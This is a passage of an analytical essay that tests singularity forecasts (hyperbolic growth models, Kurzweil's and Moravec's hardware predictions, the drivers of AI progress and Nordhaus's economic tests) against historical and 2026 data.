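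Those errors may be large. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. Even for the year 1, Kremer estimates 170 million people, while *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* starts from about 300 million. That paper, by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single increase in the growth rate explains this at least as well as gradual acceleration over ten thousand years.

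The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that unreliable ancient data weaken the case for both views. He argued that a series of steps needs more adjustable numbers than one smooth curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and that growth since 1500, where the data are best, rose too gradually to match a series of steps. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman added that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, although any *B* above 0 leads to a singularity. He also complained that most people in this debate never say how large and how independent the errors should be. Without that, every curve "fits", because the error term can absorb whatever the curve doesn't explain.

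Roodman's own checks give Garfinkel some support. He fitted the model to the data up to a given date and checked where the next figure fell in the range the model predicted. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two figures, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low in the predicted range. Random shocks shouldn't come in runs like this. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that those episodes may all be over.

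The predicted date depends most on recent growth figures. Roodman's fitted line implies that the world economy should have been growing at about 6.4% a year in 2019. It had doubled since 2000, an average of 3.7% a year. Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* gives the International Monetary Fund's projection for 2026 as 3.1%. At that rate, with *B* = 0.55, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.031), or 59 years, so output would become infinite in about 2085. The median date of 2047 requires growth to first jump back up to the fitted line.

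Open Philanthropy found that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, and attributed this to the fall in birth rates that began in the late nineteenth century. Higher output used to produce more people, who produced more ideas. Once higher incomes no longer led to more children, capital and technology were not enough to keep growth accelerating. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* therefore finds it consistent to think both that steady growth since 1880 is unsurprising and that growth could accelerate again if higher output again led to more workers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for this to happen.

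The step theory doesn't justify assuming that growth will stay steady either. Robin Hanson treated history as three exponential periods, each much faster than the last, and concluded that another step was quite likely within a century, after which the economy would double in days or weeks. The long-run record is therefore decent evidence that growth can change speed dramatically, but it provides very little evidence about when. The 2047 date should carry hardly any weight.

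### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil extended the argument to the whole history of life. His best-known chart plots milestones from the first cells to the personal computer, with how long ago each one happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line running down to the present, which Kurzweil took as evidence that evolution and technology are parts of a single accelerating process.

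Part of this pattern is built into the axes. The gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time since it happened, which rules out half of the chart. The rest comes from how people choose events. Suppose events of every kind happen at a constant rate, but the share that gets onto a list is inversely proportional to how long ago they happened. The list will then contain about as many events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago as from between 100 million and a billion years ago. The typical gap will be a fixed fraction of the time since the event, which gives a straight line on these axes without any acceleration.

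The line would also look nearly straight. If someone picked 28 dates at random between ten billion years ago and ten years ago, with each tenfold stretch of time equally likely to be chosen, a straight line would explain about 97% of the variation in the gaps between them. Kurzweil's chart does count against one theory, which hardly anyone holds, that milestones come at a constant rate and compilers remember all of them equally well.

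Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) points out another problem with the chart. Because the chart measures time back from the present, the line always runs towards the date when someone draws it. A historian in 1900 could have made a similar chart with a singularity around 1900. Kurzweil got his date of 2045 from his computing trends, because the chart can't give a future date.

The fifteen lists that Kurzweil combined came from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, so he didn't choose milestones himself to fit the chart. Older lists could be used to test whether the compilers favoured recent events. If an encyclopedia from 1900 has far more milestones from the late nineteenth century than a modern one does, at least part of the acceleration comes from compilers remembering recent events better.

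Many of the lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected them for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) and drawn the opposite conclusion. Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a larger gain in complexity. He fitted a logistic curve to the results and found that the world was near the curve's midpoint, where change is fastest. From there, change should slow and milestones come further apart.

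In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis criticised Kurzweil's use of the lists and argued that exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of a logistic curve. Kurzweil replies that this applies only to single technologies, since new ones replace them, and that the physical limits of computing are still very far away. This is a reasonable answer for computing, where such replacements have been recorded. But neither man has a measurement of "complexity" in general that would show whether the next replacement had happened.

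Modis's own forecast has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart, since it uses the same milestones and adds the doubtful assumption that the origin of life and the internet are equally important. Kurzweil expects the gaps between milestones to keep shrinking after the last one on the lists, while Modis expects them to grow, which could be checked against later events. But the result would depend on who chooses the new milestones, since one judge might count both smartphones and language models and another might count neither.

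### Huebner's decline in innovation

Another list of events seems to show that innovation is slowing down. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a US Navy physicist, took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. By his count, it was about the same in 2005 as in 1600, and his curve falls to the level of the Dark Ages in 2024. As a check, he also looked at American patents per person, which peaked around 1915.

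Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to milestone charts. Historians have limited space and can't know which recent inventions will matter. They may also record the invention of the transistor once and leave out thousands of later improvements. These biases make recent innovation look slower, whereas fading memory of the distant past makes it look faster. Patent counts are flawed too, because they depend on the law and on whether companies prefer to keep their inventions secret.

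Dividing by world population also greatly affects the result. The world had about 4.6 times as many people in 2000 as in 1875, and many of them lived in countries that did little research. Innovations per person could therefore have fallen by three-quarters while the yearly total still rose. The total matters more for an intelligence explosion, since machines could add to it without adding to the population. Huebner's figures are more relevant to whether each researcher now discovers less, which economists have since studied with better data than a list of inventions. His 2024 forecast can't be scored properly unless somebody extends the list by the same standards.

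### Which data separate the curves

Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves are hard to tell apart from early data. In the earlier example of an exponential and a hyperbolic quantity that both double in ten years, the two never differ by more than about 6% during those years, which is less than the typical error in von Foerster's fit. A logistic curve is just as hard to recognise early on. An exponential that starts out matching it is only about 11% higher when the logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, but twice as high when it reaches half. In practice the problem is worse, because researchers can adjust the constants until the curves lie closer together. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also gives a reasonable-looking fit to world population. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, gets a reasonable-looking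 fit with a logistic-style limit and no doomsday.

A long series can at least rule out a constant growth rate. World population took well over a thousand years to double after the year 1, and less than forty to double after 1950. No single exponential fits both, even if the ancient figures are wrong by a factor of two. But telling continued acceleration from a coming slowdown depends almost entirely on recent growth rates, so a series that ends too early can miss the change completely. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), for example, fits hyperbolic curves to population and output from the year 1 to 1973, a period that leaves out nearly all of the slowdown.

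A fall in the growth rate isn't conclusive either, since growth has stopped before and then resumed. In Kremer's data, the world's population did not grow between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty killed millions. An observer in 1650 could have concluded that the acceleration was over, but it continued for about three more centuries. Knowing the cause of a slowdown helps, because war and plague interrupt growth without changing the process behind it, while the process does change when parents choose smaller families as they get richer.

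The maximum a growing quantity will reach can remain unclear for decades after its growth rate peaks. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while a new study by two economists projects a peak of 9 billion in 2056.

*The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) found that the growth rate of world output fell from about 3.2% to 2.7% a year between 1980 and 2014, while output rose. The falling rate counts against hyperbolic growth over those years. It doesn't settle whether the rate will level off at about 2.5%, which would make growth exponential, or keep falling until output reaches a ceiling. The paper fits both possibilities to the same data.

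If hyperbolic growth resumed in 2026 from a rate of 3.1%, with Roodman's value of *B*, world output would be growing at 3.7% a year in 2036 and 4.7% in 2046. Booms and recessions often change annual growth by more than the 0.6-point rise in the first decade, so a single good year would not show that growth was accelerating. An average over a decade would be much more informative, but it would have to keep rising in the next decade to show sustained acceleration.

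## Comparing the predictions with computing trends

Computing power can be measured and priced, so hardware forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about growth in general. Hans Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated how many calculations a human brain performs per second, then extended the trend in computing prices to predict when a cheap computer would match it.

### Estimating the brain

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina processes about ten images per second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*,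 in the 1980s he had scaled up the same retina figure by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³.

Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

| Forecast | Brain's calculations per second | Price of a matching computer | Expected year |
|---|---:|---:|---|
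| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | About 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2023 |

Neither method is reliable. Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, and that the vision programs of the 1990s were about as efficient as they could be. Kurzweil assumed that a machine would have to imitate every connection in the brain, although a simpler program might do the same job. Nobody could check either estimate against a working artificial mind.

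The later estimates differ by a factor of 200. Kurzweil expected computing per dollar to double at least once a year, which would close that gap in less than eight years. If it doubles only every three years, closing the gap would take 23 years.

### What $1,000 buys

Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, on sale in 2019, and its RTX 5080, launched in January 2025, both had a list price of $999. The table gives their peak speeds from Nvidia's specifications. Arithmetic with fewer bits is less precise but faster, and neural networks tolerate the rounding well. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic, but notes that AI training typically uses less precise formats.

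Moravec counted instructions rather than arithmetic operations, so the table lists his 100 trillion instructions as about 30 trillion operations. This uses a rough conversion, based on real computers, from AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*.

| Arithmetic | Card on sale in 2019 (trillion operations per second) | Card launched in 2025 | 2025 card against Moravec's brain | 2025 card against Kurzweil's brain |
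|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32-bit | 13 | 56 | 1.9 times | 1/355 |
| 16-bit | 108 | 225 | 7.5 times | 1/89 |
| 8-bit | 215 | 450 | 15 times | 1/44 |
| 4-bit | 430 | 900 | 30 times | 1/22 |

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that the hardware would be available "in cheap machines in the 2020s". The forecast was right about speed on most reasonable ways of counting. In 32-bit arithmetic, the 2019 card had a little under half of the capacity Moravec estimated for the brain. In September 2020 Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, which reached 30 trillion operations per second for $699. If we skip the conversion and require 100 trillion operations per second, even the 2025 card falls short in 32-bit arithmetic, but the 2019 card is fast enough in 16-bit.

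Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was wrong on every measure, as the 2019 card fell short of his target by a factor of about 1,500 in 32-bit arithmetic, 93 in 8-bit and 46 in 4-bit. One passage of his 1999 book gives the price as $4,000 instead of $1,000. Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 would still have bought only six of the cards in 2019, which together would have been 15-fold short in 8-bit arithmetic. His 2005 book used a lower brain estimate of 10¹⁶, which halves the shortfalls. If $1,000 bought twice as much computing power by the end of 2026 as in January 2025, it would still buy only about a tenth of his original brain estimate in 4-bit arithmetic.

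These comparisons make the hardware look better than it is, because they use peak speeds and leave out memory and the rest of the computer. Moravec thought a brain would need about 100 million megabytes of memory, and the 2025 card has 16,000. Memory matters because a chip often has to wait for data before it can calculate. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

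Even computing prices for the same year can differ greatly. Grace (2015) found that Moravec's curve implied a 2015 price of $1 for a billion operations per second, and estimated the actual price at $3. Gaming cards on sale at the time offered the same peak speed for about ten cents. Anyone checking a hardware forecast should therefore choose the type of computer and arithmetic before looking up the price.

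### Whether the price fall has sped up

The economist William Nordhaus (2007) found in *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since hand calculation, depending on the standard used. The trend changed sharply around the Second World War. In a later study of the singularity hypothesis, Nordhaus reported that the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2012.

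The 53% figure almost certainly means that a dollar bought 53% more computing each year, which is a price fall of about 35%. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles every 20 months and rises 20 trillion-fold in 72 years, which fits the earlier range. If the cost had instead fallen by 53% every year, it would have dropped by a factor of more than 10²³ over the period, billions of times more than the largest improvement in the earlier paper.

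More recent measurements give different rates. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, allowed for cloud computing and new types of chip, and found that costs were still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The two $999 graphics cards show much slower progress, even after adjusting for inflation.

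| Measure | Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---:|
| Kurzweil's fitted formula | 2026 | 10 months |
| Nordhaus's standard computation | 1940–2012 | 20 months |
| AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2026 | 20 months |
| $999 graphics cards, 32-bit | 2018–2025 | 2.6 years |
| $999 graphics cards, 8-bit | 2018–2025 | 4.5 years |

The AI chip figure matches the long-run trend, but it covers only about three years. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Prices also include profits, which vary a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought nearly six times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 and H200. Much of that gap probably reflects Nvidia's profit margin, so a price war could raise performance per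 dollar without any technical progress.

The trend has probably slowed since the mid-2010s, though AI chips have shown a recovery that is too short to judge. None of these measurements shows doubling times shrinking as Kurzweil's formula requires. If we start from the 2025 card's performance in 4-bit arithmetic, $1,000 would buy the computing power Kurzweil estimates for a human brain in about 2032 at the AI chip rate, or in about 2045 at the rate for graphics cards in 8-bit arithmetic.

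Vinge predicted that hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming, and this prediction did somewhat better. The clock speeds of ordinary processors did level off around 2005, but cost is the more useful measure, and Coyle and Hampton found that the fall in the cost of computation did not slow until a decade later.

*Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (Nagy et al., 2011) provides the best statistical support for Kurzweil's claim of acceleration. It studied six series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. For all six, it could reject a constant growth rate, but not growth with shrinking doubling times. This is good evidence that progress was faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth. However, a single jump around the Second World War, like the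 one Nordhaus found, could also make a constant growth rate fit badly. Nagy and colleagues questioned whether the trends could last, and the slowdown since the mid-2010s suggests that the trend in the cost of computation did not.

### Adding error bands

A forecaster who extends a trend should also say how far off the forecast could be. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how to do this using the history of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: it falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock with a permanent effect. They then made forecasts from various past dates, using only earlier data, and checked whether the errors were as large as the model predicted. The errors roughly matched the predictions once the model allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated.

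In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error on the logarithmic scale is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of years of data. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that compounds every year. With little data and a distant target date, the second term dominates.

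We can use this to see how ambitious Kurzweil's 1999 forecast was. A $1,000 computer then ran very roughly a billion instructions per second. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2019 would have taken 24 doublings, or one every ten months. Growth at Nordhaus's 53% a year gives about 5 × 10¹² instead. If the forecaster had 20 years of data and yearly shocks were about 30% (*K* = 0.3, chosen for illustration), the 95% range extends about 40-fold either way, from 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹⁴.

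The 2019 card falls well inside this range in 32-bit arithmetic and at its upper edge in 8-bit. Kurzweil's figure is about 100 times the top of the range. The test is slightly unfair to him, because Nordhaus's rate includes some years after 1999, but a steady doubling every year would also have fallen short of his figure by a factor of 20. His forecast required the trend to speed up, which it didn't. Even the 40-fold range leaves out the uncertainty about the brain, which is larger.

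### Where the progress in AI came from

AI improved much faster than falling chip prices would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. On a constant budget, chips improving by 49% a year would have provided only about an 11-fold increase in six years. Developers got the rest by spending more and training for longer, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year.

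Kurzweil's general model allowed spending on computers to grow, but a forecast of what $1,000 buys excludes that growth by definition. His forecast that by the early 2030s the world would add 10²⁶ calculations per second of new computing power each year fits current trends better. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone matched about 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. At that rate, a year's shipments would provide roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. If TPU shipments grew that fast, they would reach 10²⁶ in about 2036, and chips from all manufacturers together would get there sooner. But if chips keep improving at their current rate, reaching 10²⁶ would require spending to rise more than a hundredfold, which will be hard to sustain.

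Better algorithms contributed even more. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same ones, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Multiplying this by the growth in training computation gives growth in "effective compute" of about 30-fold a year.

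| Source of growth in effective compute | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| More performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.6 |
| More spending and longer training | 3.4× | 1.7 |
| Better algorithms and data | 6× | 2.6 |
| Total | 30× | 4.9 |

On these figures, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extended supplied about an eighth of the doublings. The sixfold estimate is uncertain, however. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. The experiment covered only the first stage of training and left out companies' secret methods, so it probably underestimates progress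 at the leading laboratories. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher rate, sixtyfold a year, for reproducing abilities that some model already has, which is easier than reaching new ones. A commenter gives several reasons to think that rate is too high. Cheaper computing supplies less than a fifth of the doublings anywhere in this range, from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

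It may not be possible to separate gains from algorithms and gains from hardware cleanly anyway. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. The table would credit the whole gain to algorithms, although most of it would depend on the larger computers. Researchers also need computers to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which doubling the computing power for experiments, with the same research staff, speeds up software progress by about 37%.

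Anthropic has since disclosed some of its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. The company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, and Kaplan says public estimates of training computation have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate training computation may also credit it with gains that came from algorithms.

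Kaplan's claim does not cover every Claude model, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Moravec's and Kurzweil's price curves did not account for that possibility, which is much closer to Good's argument than falling chip prices are.

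### The price of a given ability

We can also measure the price of a particular result directly, without looking at hardware. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) identified the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

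Only 0.6 of the 3.7 halvings in price each year can come from chips improving by 49% a year. The rest comes from smaller models, better software and competition. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical improvement.

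*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall in prices, of 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3-fold a year to algorithms. Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two further objections. The first was that investors are subsidising the prices, which would matter most if the subsidies had grown, since a constant percentage discount does not change the rate of decline. The second was that useful work also involves retries, checking and human approval, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast as answers to test questions. The second objection is more serious for forecasts of AI's effect on research or the economy.

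### What a correct hardware forecast proves

The hardware Moravec had predicted became available in 2020 in a graphics card for video games, but human-level AI did not follow, just as it had not followed the supercomputers of 2008. His defence would be that ability follows computing power after a delay, and there is evidence for this in robotics. With 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), robots could follow a white line. With 10 they could track complex grey patches, and with 100 they could follow roads. But each time somebody had to write the program, and the price of chips did not determine how long that took.

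Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind, not to train one. At Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a brain would take about 160 years to perform 10²⁶ calculations. At Moravec's 30 trillion operations per second, it would take about 100,000 years. On either estimate, training a leading model with today's methods takes far more computing than a human brain uses while growing up, so a computer that matches the brain's speed is much too slow to train one in a reasonable time.

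Cheap hardware was still necessary, and Moravec and Kurzweil were right that cheaper computing would make AI possible. Performing 10²⁶ operations in five years on $1,000 computers from 1999 would require more than 600 million of them, at a cost of over $600 billion. Doing the same work in the same time with the 2025 graphics card, running at its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would require about $3 million worth of cards. The real costs would be much higher in both cases, but the comparison shows why nobody could have trained these models in 1999, even with today's algorithms.

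For the same reason, a missed hardware target doesn't show that AI will be late. The 2025 graphics card has less than a twentieth of the capacity Kurzweil thought a brain needed. Yet Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models a consumer card can run were a year or less behind the leading models. His 2029 date for human-level AI could still be right even though the hardware calculation behind it was wrong.

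Hardware trends provide some evidence about self-improvement, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Computing per dollar grew quickly from 1940 to 2012, but its growth then slowed, even though far more people were working on chips than in earlier decades. This slowdown counts against the feedback loop in Kurzweil's model, but it is weaker evidence about Good's, because the design programs automated only parts of the work and people still made the main decisions.

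## Comparing the predictions with productivity and economic growth

A dollar bought about 20 trillion times as much computing in 2012 as in 1940, but the rest of the American economy changed far more slowly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour worked has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947 and is now less than six times its 1947 level. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argued that growth in computing will spread to the whole economy only if information can easily replace other goods and inputs. Consumers "cannot eat the electronic output", and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

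### How a fast-growing sector can stop mattering

Overall growth is the average growth of different goods, weighted by spending on each. Suppose the output of information grows 50% a year, everything else grows 1%, and information takes 10% of spending. Overall growth is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%. If information's share of spending falls to 5% while its output still grows 50% a year, overall growth falls to 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.45%.

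Whether the share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which people increase their use of one good relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. The good's share of spending falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1, because the extra purchases then outweigh the lower price. The table continues the example for 28 years, starting from a share of 10%.

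| Elasticity of substitution | Information's share after 28 years | Overall growth by then |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.7% | 1.3% a year |
| 1 | 10% | 5.9% a year |
| 1.25 | 50% | 25.5% a year |

An elasticity of 0.8 leads to near-stagnation and one of 1.25 leads to a boom, but economists have trouble telling such values apart in real data.

### Nordhaus's model

Substitution can happen in what people buy or in how firms produce. When consumers shift their spending towards information, overall growth rises, but only up to the growth rate of the information sector. Nordhaus called this a demand-side singularity in 2015, but rejected the name in a revised version, Nordhaus (2017), because growth has a ceiling.

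There is no such ceiling when firms replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. In Nordhaus's model, output *Y* depends on *AK* and *L*. *K* is the amount of information capital, *A* is how productive each unit of it is, and *L* stands for labour and all other inputs. The growth rate of output, written *g*(*Y*), is

*g*(*Y*) = *α*[*g*(*A*) + *g*(*K*)] + (1 − *α*)*g*(*L*)

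where *α* is capital's share of income. People save a fixed fraction *s* of output and invest it in more capital, and *A* grows at a constant rate *h*. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour then decides what happens:

- If it is below 1, capital's share falls towards zero. Growth slows to the growth rate of labour, and better computers eventually make no difference.
- If it is exactly 1, capital's share stays the same and growth settles at a constant rate.
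- If it is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. Output becomes proportional to *AK*, and its growth rate approaches *h* + *sc*e^(*ht*), where *c* is a constant, minus the rate at which capital wears out.

In the last case, the economy consists almost entirely of information machines producing more information machines. The growth rate rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing.

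Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share reaches about 80%. After about 70 years, growth is too high to fit on his chart. Wages grow by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of total income approaches zero.

By contrast, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon believed in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus traced the difference to Simon's assumption that capital's share would hardly change, which is the middle case above.

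### The tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in American data. The 2015 paper has one test of consumer spending and six of production. The 2017 revision and the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), each have six tests of production. Both drop the tests of capital-goods prices and wages, and add tests of the elasticity and of whether official statistics are missing productivity growth. The 2017 revision still discusses consumer spending but doesn't count it as one of the tests.

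Where the table gives three growth rates, they are for 1960–1990, 1990–2000 and 2000–2012 (2013 for wages).

| Test | What a singularity predicts | What Nordhaus found | Projected date | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly the other way | None | 2015 |
| Total factor productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | None | All |
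| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years | All |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.4%, 1.5%, then 0.5% a year | None | 2015 |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises faster and faster | Changed by −0.5%, −1.2%, then −0.2% a year | None | All |
| Information's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | More than a century away | All |
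| Real wages | Growth speeds up | Grew 1.8%, 2.0%, then 1.1% a year | None | 2015 |
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, and unclear on which side | None | 2017, 2021 |
| Productivity growth missing from the statistics | Appears as faster growth in industries that use computers | No general speed-up | None | 2017, 2021 |

In 2015 Nordhaus counted five negative results and two positive ones. In 2017 he counted four negative or ambiguous results and two weakly positive ones. Both times he concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

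The consumer test used up to 90 categories of spending, with data going back to 1929. When the relative price of a category rose by 10%, its share of spending typically rose by about 2%, so consumers spent a growing share of their money on categories that were becoming relatively more expensive. The economist William Baumol called this pattern the cost disease. In the industries Nordhaus could measure well, it slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and by much less if he left out petrol. After 1990 the pattern reversed, but too weakly to distinguish from chance.

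The two positive results are weaker than they look. Nordhaus didn't know why capital's share was rising, and thought housing and measurement errors might explain much of the rise. He got the date of 2100 by extending a straight line from a share of about 40% to the 80% level in his simulation. But the share in the simulation responds to the growth of capital, which speeds up, so it doesn't rise in a straight line. The date would therefore be too late if the model were right.

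Information's share of capital rose mainly because firms owned more software and research. The share of computers and other information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% between 1990 and 2012, because prices fell faster than purchases rose. Information capital would reach 80% of all capital in about 2150 if its share kept rising at the average rate since 1960, but it would take more than four hundred years at the rate since 1990.

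The elasticity is the most important parameter in the model, and the evidence on it is the least clear. Estimates in the studies Nordhaus reviewed range from 0.7 to 1.25. His own estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if he assumed that technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allowed it to favour one of them steadily. In a simple regression, both estimates differ significantly from 1, in opposite directions, but neither does once he corrects for errors that persist from year to year. Robin Hanson, discussing the 2015 paper in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, thought the best estimates were below 1.

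Even a reliable estimate below 1 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would not rule out a singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which capital and labour can be poor substitutes at any given moment, yet output becomes infinite in finite time. As firms accumulate data and capital, machines take over more kinds of task, until labour hardly matters.

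Nordhaus's model also differs from Good's argument. As Hanson pointed out, growth accelerates in the model although the rate of innovation never changes. Capital becomes 10% more productive each year however many machines there are, so the machines never get faster at improving themselves. The acceleration comes entirely from building more machines. The failed tests are therefore good evidence that this kind of singularity had not begun by about 2014, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion.

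### The newest American figures

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs an updated set of these tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information's share of capital. It drops the elasticity and the missing productivity growth because they are hard to track.

The lab also drops capital per unit of output as a test, because the ratio might fall in a singularity as each machine produces more. Nordhaus predicted a rise, but his model allows for a rise or a fall. The ratio should rise 32-fold as capital's share of income goes from 40% to 80% (with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25) if we count a computer as two when it is twice as fast, but it could fall if we still count it as one. The test therefore depends on how well statisticians adjust for quality.

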